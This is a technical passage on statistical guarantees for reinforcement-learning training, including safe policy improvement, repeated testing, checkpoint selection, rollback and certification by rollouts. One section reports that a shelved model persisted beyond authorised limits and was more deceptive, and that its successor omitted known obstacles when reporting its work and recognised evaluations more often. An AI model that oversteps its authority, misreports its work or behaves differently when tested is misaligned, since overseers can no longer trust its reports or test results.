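Σ e(s, a) |new(a|s) − baseline(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions a, and e(s, a) is an error limit that shrinks as 1/√n when the data contain n trials of that action. Suppose two actions have error limits of 0.1 and 0.4. Moving a probability of p from one to the other costs 0.5p, so a budget of ε = 0.1 allows a shift of 20 percentage points.

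Nadjahi and colleagues described this method, Soft-SPIBB, as provably safe. Their main proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. The average error limit at the next step must be at most κ times the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this assumption fails even in very simple environments. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of two final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state, they contain about 50 to each final state, so the error limit at each final state is about 1.41 (√2) times as large as at the first. With γ = 0.95, the assumption requires this factor to be below 1.05.

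With more than two final states, the limit grows further, so there is a counterexample for every γ between 0 and 1. Scholl and colleagues also checked random environments like those in the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of dataset and baseline for which the assumption held everywhere.

The original paper had a second theorem that does not need this assumption. It applies only to an *advantageous* policy, meaning one whose actions in every state have, on average, at least as high a value as the baseline's. The algorithm guarantees such a policy in the estimated environment only if it stops after one round of optimisation. Scholl and colleagues also found a gap in this theorem's proof. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of values computed from an estimated environment, but the inequality applies to averages of independent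 observations, and these values are not such averages.

Their repair has two parts. The new algorithm estimates the value of each action by averaging the returns that followed it in the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies if those returns are independent. It then requires the new policy to be advantageous according to these estimates in every state, in addition to staying within the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ,

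performance(new) − performance(baseline) ≥ −εG / (1 − γ),

where G is the largest possible absolute value of the return. The proof uses the performance difference lemma from the previous section. The estimated advantage of the new policy is never negative, and the budget limits the error in that estimate to εG at each step. Adding up these errors with discounting gives the bound. The independence condition is demanding, because returns measured from neighbouring steps of the same episode share most of their rewards.

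Although its proof was flawed, the original algorithm did slightly better than the repaired version in 10,000 runs on each of two test problems. Another variant without a guarantee, which limits increases but not decreases in the probability of uncertain actions, had the best average performance and 1% CVaR of the SPIBB family.

### How much data the guarantees need

One of those problems, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and five actions. A boat earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. The baseline scores 29.5, random actions score 20.7, and the best policy scores 43.1.

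Scholl and colleagues calculated the threshold N, the number of trials of an action in a state, needed to keep SPIBB's penalty to at most 8 points. They give 1,832,114, although their formula gives about 2.07 million with δ = 0.05. When they tuned SPIBB for performance instead, the best threshold was seven, for which the penalty in the theorem is about 4,300 points, more than 50 times the range of possible returns. The theorem therefore does not explain why SPIBB worked well in these experiments.

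Even the 8-point guarantee is weak. It allows performance to drop to 21.5, barely better than random actions.

The table shows the 1% CVaR of methods whose settings Scholl and colleagues chose so that the bounds would be useful. The two repaired versions of Soft-SPIBB differ only in how they calculate the error limits, and both guarantee a score of at least 21.5. DUIPI, an older method, estimates the variance of each action's value.

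| Steps of data | Repaired, Hoeffding limits | Repaired, variance-based limits | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

All the bounds held in all 10,000 runs, but with 50,000 steps or fewer the methods barely changed the baseline. DUIPI gave the best results with more data, though its bound uses an approximate variance and assumes that the values are normally distributed.

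The requirement is higher still if the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, as when the data record doctors' decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates these probabilities from the data and adds a second penalty for errors in the estimate. In a problem with 25 states, five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.95, returns lie between −20 and 20. Keeping the second penalty below 1 point takes about 315,000 episodes if the extra failure probability is 2%.

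Knowledge about the environment can reduce these numbers. In Petrik and colleagues' battery problem, the physics of charging was known, so they only had to estimate how the price moves among ten levels, not the outcomes of 1,000 combinations of state and action. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) develops this idea for environments where the unknown probabilities have a known structure.

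Another source of knowledge is a list of unsafe states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines safe policy improvement with a *shield*, which restricts the actions the new policy may take based on the dataset and such a list. The shielded version had better average and worst-case performance than the unshielded one, particularly with little data.

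### What happens after many tests

A developer who keeps improving a system has to test many candidates. Suppose 100 candidates are all worse than the baseline, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The repeated algorithm of Thomas and colleagues has this problem because its guarantee applies separately to each test.

The standard solution is to divide the total failure probability among the tests. If each of 100 tests uses δ = 0.0005, the probability of any error is at most 100 × 0.0005, or 5%, even if the tests are not independent. For a Hoeffding bound, the margin is 59% wider than at δ = 0.05, so each test needs about 2.5 times as much data to keep the same margin.

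If the developer doesn't know how many tests there will be, test number k can use an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than δ, the total allowed across all tests. With a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the hundredth gets about 0.0005%. The hundredth test needs about four times as much data as a single test at 5%.

Dividing δ does not help if the developer reuses test data to choose later candidates. In the strict version of their repeated algorithm, Thomas and colleagues discard the test set after each policy change. In their experiments they keep it, because larger test sets give tighter bounds. Earlier test results then influence which policies the algorithm uses, and therefore what data it collects, so the guarantee holds strictly only until the first policy change. They expect the resulting error to be small.

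The developer must also decide which baseline to use after a change. If each accepted policy becomes the new baseline, the loss that the test allows can recur with each change. In Wet Chicken, two changes with an allowed loss of 8 points each could reduce the score from 29.5 to 13.5, well below the score of random actions. Keeping the original baseline prevents this, but a later policy may then lose all the improvement made since that baseline.

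Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, apply repeated testing to a program that plans a car's movements. Their system trains a candidate policy with an objective like PPO's and calculates a lower bound on its performance using importance sampling and the bootstrap. It adopts the candidate only if the bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. Hand-written driving rules take over when the learned policy does not outperform them. They report returns 44.7% higher than PPO's when another car suddenly cuts in and 108.2% higher in emergency braking.

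Hu and colleagues describe the result as monotonic improvement, but these gains do not show how often the test accepts a worse policy. The bootstrap is only approximate, and the risk of wrongly accepting a policy grows with each update. Hu and colleagues also scale returns from −1 to 1, which adds a further risk. If the sample misses rare episodes with very large weights, and those episodes are crashes with negative returns, the new policy looks better than it is and may pass the test. Thomas and colleagues scale returns from 0 to 1, so missing such episodes makes the new policy look worse than it is, and the developer usually keeps the baseline.

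## Training several times and choosing among runs and checkpoints

A test against the baseline keeps a bad policy out of use but does not produce a better one. To get one, the developer can train again. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, all k runs fail with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.1, the chance that three runs all fail is 0.1%. Repeating training to reduce the chance of failure is called *confidence boosting*, and it works with any algorithm, including deep-network methods that no theorem covers.

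Boosting can also turn a guarantee about the average run into one about the policy the developer keeps. Suppose a proof shows that the returned policy falls short of the best return by 5% on average. By Markov's inequality, each run has at most a 50% chance of falling short by 10% or more, so the chance that ten independent runs all do is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The guarantee doesn't cover reward lost during training, which adds up over all ten runs, so the method is better suited to training in a simulator than on hospital patients.

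The number of runs needed depends heavily on p, the probability that a single run fails. An algorithm that fails half the time needs ten runs to reduce the chance that they all fail to about 0.1%. Search-R1, which collapsed in nine of ten runs, would need 66 runs at that rate. But developers rarely know p. For example, M-ASK's ten runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate of 26%, and at that rate the chance that three new runs all collapse would be 1.7%.

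### How many rollouts the choice takes

The developer still has to find out which run succeeded. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the developer plays m rollouts with each of the k policies and keeps the one with the highest average. The chosen policy can be worse than the best one by ε or more only if the best policy scores at least ε/2 below its true performance, or another policy scores at least ε/2 above its own. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each of these k errors to exp(−mε²/2). Adding them up gives

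P(chosen policy is worse than the best by ε or more) ≤ k exp(−mε²/2).

To keep this probability below η, the developer needs

m = (2/ε²) ln(k/η)

rollouts per policy. The table uses η = 0.001.

| Difference to detect, ε | Rollouts per policy, 3 runs | Rollouts per policy, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 1,602 | 1,843 |
| 0.05 | 6,406 | 7,369 |

If good runs produce a robot that crosses the course 90% of the time and failed runs produce one that never does, 20 rollouts of each policy are enough to tell them apart. With three runs that each fail with probability p = 0.1, the total chance of ending up with a failed policy is then at most 0.2%. This includes a 0.1% chance that all three runs fail and at most a 0.1% chance of choosing a failed policy when a good one is available. Separating policies whose success rates differ by five percentage points takes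 thousands of rollouts, but choosing the worse one lowers the success rate by only five points.

As with any policy picked for its test score, the developer needs fresh rollouts to state how good the winner is.

### When one cause ruins every run

The formula pᵏ assumes that runs fail for separate reasons. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the reward is faulty, which ruins every run. The chance of total failure is then

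0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ᵏ.

This is 11.8% for one run, 3.0% for two and 2.1% for three. It never drops below 2%, so almost all the benefit comes from the first three runs.

Repeated success does not rule out a fault shared by all the runs, because ten runs with the same reward test that reward only once. Changing the seed changes the initial weights and the data, but not the reward, the learning rate or the software. A developer who suspects one of those three has to vary it between runs.

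Weaker dependence between runs also matters. Suppose the settings are sound in half of all projects and no run fails, while in the other half each run fails with probability 0.2. The average failure rate is 10%, but three runs all fail in 0.4% of projects, four times the 0.1% expected if runs failed independently at the average rate.

Additional runs can make the result worse if the developer chooses among them using the same faulty reward that trained them. When the network described earlier learned from its own majority answers, 17 of 42 runs collapsed while earning the maximum reward. At that rate, a single run collapses 40% of the time. With three runs, at least one collapses 79% of the time, and the developer picks it if collapsed runs always look best. The developer therefore needs a separate measure of success to choose a run, such as answers that somebody has checked.

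### Choosing a checkpoint within one run

A developer with only one run can still choose among its checkpoints. This can recover a good policy from a run that collapsed, such as the LunarLander run described earlier, which ended far below its peak. It does not help if the run never learned.

Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which policy to return. The simplest rule keeps the last policy. The "train" rule keeps the policy with the best average score over the 50 most recent training episodes. The "validation" rule regularly tests the current policy on five separate episodes and keeps the policy that scores best. The tests are spaced so that they add about 20% to the resources used for learning. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds for each task.

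They measured how far a run had dropped by its *degradation*:

(best − current) / (best − min(current, average so far)),

where each term is the performance of policies in that run. It is 0 when the current policy is the best so far, and 1 when it is no better than the run's average. Run C from the earlier table scored 0, 50, 80, 20, 70 and 80. Its degradation is 1 at the score of 20 and 0.28 at the score of 70.

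The table shows how often validation picked the better policy, excluding ties.

| Degradation | Better than the last policy | Better than the "train" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because high degradation means that the last policy is far below the best, so almost any sensible rule would beat it. Large drops were also uncommon. The researchers divided each task into an initial, a learning and a convergence phase, and median degradation was below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations of task and phase. In 20 of the 21, the last policy's median score was at least three quarters of the way from the run's worst policy to its best. Checkpoint selection therefore mostly protects against the occasional run that ends badly, and the developer does not know beforehand which runs those will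 be.

The "train" rule was only slightly better than keeping the last policy. Its 50 episodes come from several successive policies, and PPO has already used the same data to compute its updates, so the estimates can be too optimistic.

However, a five-episode test often misses rare failures. The LunarLander policy that scored below −100 in five of 100 episodes would have no such episode in 77% of five-episode tests. Comparing many checkpoints also inflates the best score. If 100 equally good checkpoints have episode returns with a standard deviation of 50, the highest five-episode average will be about 56 points above their true average return. Validation can usually find a good checkpoint, but the validation score doesn't guarantee how well that checkpoint will perform.

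### Accepting or rejecting each update

An algorithm can also test each change during training instead of choosing at the end. *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) does this with TD3, which keeps two copies of its policy. The *online* copy changes at every update, and the *target* copy normally follows it slowly. In the paper's version, the target stays fixed until the online copy proves better.

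Every 10,000 or 50,000 steps, depending on the task, the algorithm plays ten episodes with each copy. It then computes

t = (online average − target average) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of returns. If t is high enough to indicate an improvement with confidence 1 − δ, the online copy becomes the new target. Tessler and colleagues got good results with δ between 0.1 and 0.2. For example, if both standard deviations are 60, an advantage of 50 points gives t = 1.86. So large a value would occur only about 3% of the time if the two were equally good, so the algorithm accepts the change. An advantage of 20 points gives 23%, and the algorithm keeps the old target.

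On two pendulum tasks, ordinary TD3 found an optimal policy but could lose it soon afterwards. The test made such losses less likely, and across six tasks it reduced both the size of sudden drops and the variation within runs. Each task had only five seeds. A simpler rule, which compared averages without testing the old policy again, limited sudden drops about as well.

The errors add up, as they do in repeated tests against a baseline. With 100 tests at δ = 0.1, a run whose online copy never improves could wrongly accept about ten changes. Most of these changes would make the policy only slightly worse. In the example above, a policy worse by 50 points would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

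Rare failures are a bigger problem, because the test assumes that returns are normally distributed. Suppose the old policy always scores 990, while the new one scores 1,000 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 950. Ten episodes have a 60% chance of including no failure, in which case the algorithm accepts the worse policy with apparent certainty.

After a rejection, the online copy keeps training from its current state. If it never recovers from a collapse, the target remains safe but the run makes no further progress. Tessler and colleagues therefore claim stability with high probability but do not guarantee that the method converges to a good policy.

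### Going back to a checkpoint

*Rollback* restores an earlier checkpoint and continues training from there. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used it for a nine-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching the web and examining images. Their rule looks for a sharp fall in entropy, which alone may only mean that the model is becoming more confident, together with a stalled score. If H and a are the moving averages of entropy and of answer scores, it triggers at update u when

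H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ h and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ c

for several checks in a row, where the developer sets the interval w and the limits h and c. A run that has simply finished learning can also meet both conditions. Rolling it back wastes computing time but does little other harm if the developer keeps the latest checkpoint too.

The method restores the policy and the optimiser's running averages. It then increases the reward for varied choices and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, because keeping the same settings might lead to the same collapse.

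The evidence comes from one run, which the researchers resumed from step 20 and followed to step 25. Entropy recovered, and the model scored higher on separate questions than the original continuation. But they tested the resumed model with a limit of 75 tool calls. With a limit of 50, it scored 35.7% instead of 42.3% on the same benchmark, so part of the gain could come from the higher limit. They also changed two settings at once and did not try resuming with the old settings, under which the run might also have recovered by chance.

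Five steps are also too few to show whether the lower learning rate prevents a collapse or only delays it. If the rule that Song and colleagues found for training on old data also applied here, the lower rate would delay a collapse by only a third.

The guarantee from rollback depends on whether the cause of the collapse recurs. Let q be the probability that a continuation from the checkpoint collapses again. If the continuations are independent, m of them all collapse with probability q^m. With q = 0.5, five attempts leave a 3% chance of total failure, as in confidence boosting. If the cause is a faulty reward or damage already present in the checkpoint, q may be 1, in which case more attempts will not help. After three collapses in a row, the 95% lower confidence bound on q is 37%, which is a good reason to change the settings or return to an earlier checkpoint.

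The developer still has the saved checkpoint in every case, so rolling back loses only what the run gained after that point, provided the checkpoint was good. Rolling back does not guarantee further progress.

### Voting among policies trained on separate data

Corrupted training data can ruin every run that uses it. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for policies trained on a fixed set of recorded episodes. It splits the episodes into separate parts, trains one policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action.

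A fixed formula assigns each episode to one part of the training data using only that episode's contents, so changing one episode does not move any others. Adding or removing an episode therefore affects at most one policy, the one trained on that part. Replacing an episode counts as two changes because the old and new versions may be in different parts.

With K changes, at most K policies can switch their votes. Each switch can take one vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. The action is therefore certain to stay the same if

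margin > 2K.

Suppose 32 of 50 policies vote to brake and 18 to accelerate. The margin is 14, so the car will still brake after any six additions or deletions, or any three replacements.

This certificate covers one action in one state. To bound the total return, the method lists every action that K changes could cause, follows each resulting path to the end, and takes the lowest return. Wu and colleagues do this only for deterministic environments with a fixed starting state, since otherwise there would be many more paths.

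Tests of the method covered two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a highway-driving task. Splitting the data into more parts generally gave stronger certificates. In Freeway, where the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next, adding up votes over several recent states also helped. In the other two environments, voting on the current state alone was often better.

The guarantee limits how much a few bad episodes can change the result, but it does not ensure that the result is good. If every episode contains the same error in its recorded rewards, all 50 policies learn from it. Each policy has only a fiftieth of the data, which may be too little to learn from. The guarantee also holds only if retraining on an unchanged part of the data gives the same policy, which requires at least a fixed seed.

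Voting can also protect against unlucky seeds. If each of 50 policies fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least half fail is about one in a trillion. But successful policies may choose different actions. If some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the majority may change halfway and steer the robot into the obstacle. Confidence boosting avoids this problem because it uses a single policy throughout, and it needs only one successful run.

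### One run that is too expensive to repeat

When a developer can do only one training run, the main protections are saved checkpoints, rollback and a final test before release. The test reduces the chance of releasing a bad model, but it doesn't make the run more likely to succeed. For example, if the run has a 10% chance of producing a bad model and the test misses 5% of bad models, the developer has a 0.5% chance of releasing a bad model and a 9.5% chance of rejecting one and having no replacement.

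OpenAI rejected a finished model in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model told users about its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

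The model had learned its tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an improvement in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. A test of task performance alone might therefore have favoured the new model. If the training encouraged the model to persist beyond those limits, it would have done so with every seed, and repeating the run unchanged would probably not have fixed the problem. OpenAI has not said whether this was the cause.

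OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model OpenAI accepted was therefore still worse in at least one respect than the one already in use. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes its behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use.

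## Certifying the policy that a run has produced

After training, a developer can certify the resulting policy by testing it on fresh rollouts, and no longer has to predict how the run will turn out. Search-R1 usually collapses, but a good model from one of its successful runs could receive the same certificate as an equally good model from a method that never collapses. The failure probability δ now covers only the choice of test episodes, not the seed or data of the training run.

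### Bounds on the mean, the tail and the failure rate

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives four bounds that hold for any robot, any policy and any distribution of results. Each episode has a cost, and lower is better. The developer runs n independent rollouts and sorts their costs from lowest to highest, J₁ ≤ J₂ ≤ … ≤ Jₙ.

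The first bound is for a quantile, the cost that a share τ of episodes do not exceed. The bound is J_k, where k is the smallest number for which

P(X ≤ k − 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

and X is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability τ. J_k lies below the true quantile only if at least k rollouts cost less than that quantile. Each rollout does so with a chance of at most τ, so the probability of this is at most δ. For the 95% quantile and δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 59 rollouts, and with exactly 59 the bound is the highest cost observed.

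For the CVaR, here the average over the most expensive 1 − τ of episodes, let ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and let J_max be the highest possible cost. The bound is

[εJ_max + (k/n − ε − τ)J_k + (J_{k+1} + … + Jₙ)/n] / (1 − τ),

where k is now the smallest number with k/n ≥ ε + τ. In effect, the formula assumes that a share ε of all episodes have the highest possible cost, and fills the rest of the tail with the worst costs observed. Setting τ = 0 gives the bound on the mean. The fourth bound, for the failure rate, is the Clopper-Pearson bound described earlier.

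Suppose the walking robot takes 20 seconds to cross the course in 970 of 1,000 rollouts and 60 seconds in the other 30. A timer ends any episode that reaches 100 seconds. The results below use δ = 0.05 for each bound.

| Quantity | Observed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 21.2 s | 24.3 s |
| 95% quantile | 20 s | 20 s |
| Mean of the slowest 5% | 44 s | 91 s |
| Share of episodes over 20 s | 3% | about 4% |

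The CVaR bound is loose because ε is 3.9%, so episodes of 100 seconds could make up more than three quarters of the slowest 5%. With 100,000 rollouts and the same proportions, the bound drops to 50 seconds. A bound on the mean or the CVaR also requires a known maximum cost. Without one, an episode too rare to appear in the sample could have a cost so high that it raised the true value above any bound. The quantile bound needs no maximum because it does not depend on how bad the worst episodes are.

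Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant". They used 100 rollouts per bound and δ = 0.2, and repeated each calculation 1,000 times. All four bounds held at least 80% of the time, as the theorems require. The bounds on the quantile and the failure rate were close to the true values, while those on the mean and the CVaR were looser. The robots followed fixed sequences of actions found by an optimiser rather than policies from reinforcement learning, but the theorems apply to both.

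Choosing the policy with the best certificate weakens the guarantee. If a developer certifies m policies separately, each with error probability δ, and keeps the one with the lowest bound, the probability that this bound holds might be only (1 − δ)^m. For 20 policies and δ = 0.2, that is about 1%. Vincent and colleagues therefore compute each bound with an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), or 0.011 in this example. They tested this with a simulated hand that turned an egg of uncertain weight and friction. The uncorrected bound on the best of 20 plans held less often than the required 80% of the time, while the corrected bound met that requirement. A developer can avoid the correction by choosing a policy first and then certifying only that one on fresh rollouts.

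### PAC-Bayes certificates

*PAC-Bayes* bounds let a developer use the same data to train a predictor and to certify it. They apply to networks with random weights. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over the weights, called the *prior*. Training turns it into another distribution, the *posterior*. Suppose the loss on each prediction lies between 0 and 1, and let L̂ and L be the observed and true average loss of networks sampled from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

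kl(L̂, L) ≤ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / N,

where N is the number of independent observations, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The bound is the largest L that satisfies the inequality. It becomes weaker as training moves the weights further from the prior. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.025 and an observed loss of 5%, the bound is 8.2% if training left the distribution unchanged and 11.8% if KL is 20.

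Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, applied this to REDQ, an actor-critic algorithm that controls simulated bodies. They froze each trained policy and recorded 100 episodes. They then trained a second network to predict the policy's discounted return from a given state, and computed a bound on that network's squared error.

The certificate therefore covers the accuracy of the predictions, not the performance of the policy. A robot that falls at the first step of every episode could get an excellent certificate, because its return is very predictable. To learn whether the policy is good, the developer has to look at the predicted returns or apply one of the bounds above to the 100 episodes.

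A prior trained on part of the data is usually closer to the posterior, which reduces KL. The simple way is to train the prior on half the episodes and compute the bound on the other half. The recursive method uses six parts, with 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50 episodes. At each stage, the network from the previous stage serves as the prior, and the method computes

new bound = bound on (new loss − ½ × previous loss) + ½ × previous bound.

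The difference between the two losses can vary less than the new loss alone, which makes it easier to bound. The halving also limits the effect of the early stages, which have little data. The first bound contributes only 1/32 of its value to the last one. But splitting the procedure into six stages leaves each with only a sixth of δ.

Tasdighi and colleagues tested five kinds of body, including a hopper and a humanoid, with five training seeds each. They report that more stages generally gave tighter bounds, but in their tables the complete six-stage bound was looser than the simple half-and-half bound for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies. The six-stage bound was 1.7 to 1.9 times the error measured on 100 new episodes for the half-cheetah, and 2.4 to 2.9 times for the humanoid. For one hopper policy from early in training, the normalised error was 0.155 and the bound was 2.85.

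The theorem also requires the N observations to be independent, but successive states of one episode resemble each other. Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or fifth state and treated the kept states as independent, which reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. If the 1,000 observations in the example above came from 100 episodes and those within an episode were nearly identical, the appropriate N would be close to 100, and the bound would be 35% instead of 11.8%.

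### Tasks the policy has not seen

A warehouse robot may meet a different floor, load and layout in every building, so a certificate from one building does not cover the next. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas et al., 2021) derives a guarantee for new environments from a random sample of environments. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer et al., 2026) notes that this analysis assumes exact knowledge of the policy's performance in each sampled environment. In practice, the developer can only estimate that performance from rollouts.

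Their own method allows for both kinds of uncertainty. The developer draws n tasks at random from those the policy might meet and plays m rollouts in each. For every task, the developer computes a lower confidence bound on performance, which is false with probability at most β. Let k be the number of tasks whose lower bound falls short of the required performance B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy then reaches B in at least a share 1 − ε of all tasks, where ε is the solution of

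P(X ≥ K) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(Y ≤ n − K).

X is the number of correct bounds among the n − k that passed, if each is correct with probability 1 − β. Y is the number of sampled tasks in which the policy falls short, if it falls short in a share ε of all tasks. K is the number of passing bounds that must be correct. The method tries every K, keeps the smallest ε, and divides δ by n + 1 to account for this search.

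The table shows the formula's results for the sample sizes in the paper's continuous-control and navigation experiments, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. The results are calculated as if every rollout succeeded, so they are the best certificates possible with these values.

| Tasks | Rollouts per task | Certified success rate in a task | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 91% | 80% |
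| 100 | 300 | 97% | 88% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 99% | 93% |

If the developer knew the policy's exact performance in each of the 200 tasks, passing all 200 would certify 97.7% of all tasks instead of 93%. More rollouts in the same tasks raise the values in the third column, but those in the last column depend mainly on the number of tasks.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid with two slippery bridges, on simulated walkers and cheetahs of varying mass and size, and on a navigation robot with varying instructions. They compared the certificates with estimates from ten million episodes per environment. The certificates held in every case and were close to the estimates.

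A new building may be among the 7% of tasks that the certificate does not cover, and the robot might fail there every time. The certificate also concerns average performance within a task. A guarantee for a single episode in a new task can use only one rollout from each sampled task, because rollouts in the same task are not independent draws from the whole range of tasks.

The same calculation would work with training runs in place of tasks, because it needs only independent draws and a lower bound for each. Fifty runs with 100 successful rollouts each would certify that a new run has at least an 80% chance of returning a policy that succeeds 91% of the time. That would be a guarantee about the training procedure, but it would require training 50 times.

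### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A thousand rollouts without a failure put a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That may be good enough for a robot that works alone, but a system that handles a million episodes a day could still fail 3,000 times daily. If the true rate were 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day, a test of a thousand rollouts would have a 37% chance of finding none. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes about three million rollouts without a failure.

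In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early study of this problem, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. One typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would have needed more episodes than the training took.

They therefore trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from the failures of earlier versions of the policy during training. To search for a failure, the tester generates many random starts, which takes almost no computation, and runs an episode only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The table gives the median over five policies for each task.

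| Task | Random testing | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 episodes per failure | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes per failure | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which replays the starting conditions that caused failures during training, was often better than random testing. But it can miss every remaining failure if the policy has learned to handle exactly those conditions.

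### What a directed search does to the statistical claim

A failure found by directed search proves that the policy can fail, but it cannot be used to estimate the failure rate, because the tested starts are not a random sample. For the same reason, the usual formula does not apply when the search finds no failures, so a thousand episodes without a failure from hand-picked starts do not show that the failure rate in use is below 0.3%.

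To estimate the rate, the tester has to weight the results by importance sampling. Each failure counts in proportion to

w = (frequency of this start in use) / (frequency of this start in the test),

and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of test episodes. The best test frequency for a start is proportional to its frequency in use times the square root of its failure probability. A start that is 100 times as risky should therefore appear ten times as often, relative to its frequency in use.

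Suppose 1% of the walking robot's episodes begin on ice, where it falls 5% of the time, and it never falls on dry ground. The true failure rate is 0.05%. A random test of 1,000 episodes would include about ten icy starts and probably no fall. If half the test episodes start on ice instead, the tester should see about 25 falls, each weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is then 25 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.05%, which matches the true rate.

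If the robot also falls in 0.1% of dry episodes, for a reason the predictor missed, the true failure rate is about 0.15%. The 500 dry tests still have a 61% chance of containing no fall, and the tester would then estimate about 0.05%. With no falls, those 500 tests give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate on dry ground, whereas the random test, with about 990 dry episodes, would have given 0.3%. Directed testing needs fewer episodes to measure the failures that the predictor predicts, but it gives less evidence about all the others.

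Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. For driving, directed testing needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. They checked the estimates against millions of ordinary episodes, more than a developer with limited resources could run. The weighted estimate is correct on average if the test can reach every start from which the policy can fail, but its accuracy depends on the predictor. If the finished policy fails in ways that its earlier versions did not, the test may rarely visit the dangerous starts. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the directed one, which at most doubles the number of episodes needed.

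Directed testing can also help a developer choose among checkpoints. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With directed testing, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

### When the tests differ from use

All these certificates assume the test episodes come from the conditions in which the policy will be used. Suppose the robot passes 1,000 rollouts on dry ground, but 2% of its episodes in use are on ice, where it falls half the time. Its failure rate is then 1%, more than three times the certified limit. If the developer certifies dry and icy conditions separately, they can combine the two bounds for any mix of the two, but this only works for conditions the developer has thought of.

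Most robot tests take place in a simulator, which never matches reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues measure the simulator's error by a number α. For any cost level, the share of episodes at or below that level is at most α higher in the simulator than in reality. The real failure rate therefore exceeds the simulated one by at most α.

An error that the developer ignores does more damage as the number of rollouts grows. For the bounds on the mean and the CVaR, the failure probability rises from δ to as much as

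exp(−2n(ε − α)²).

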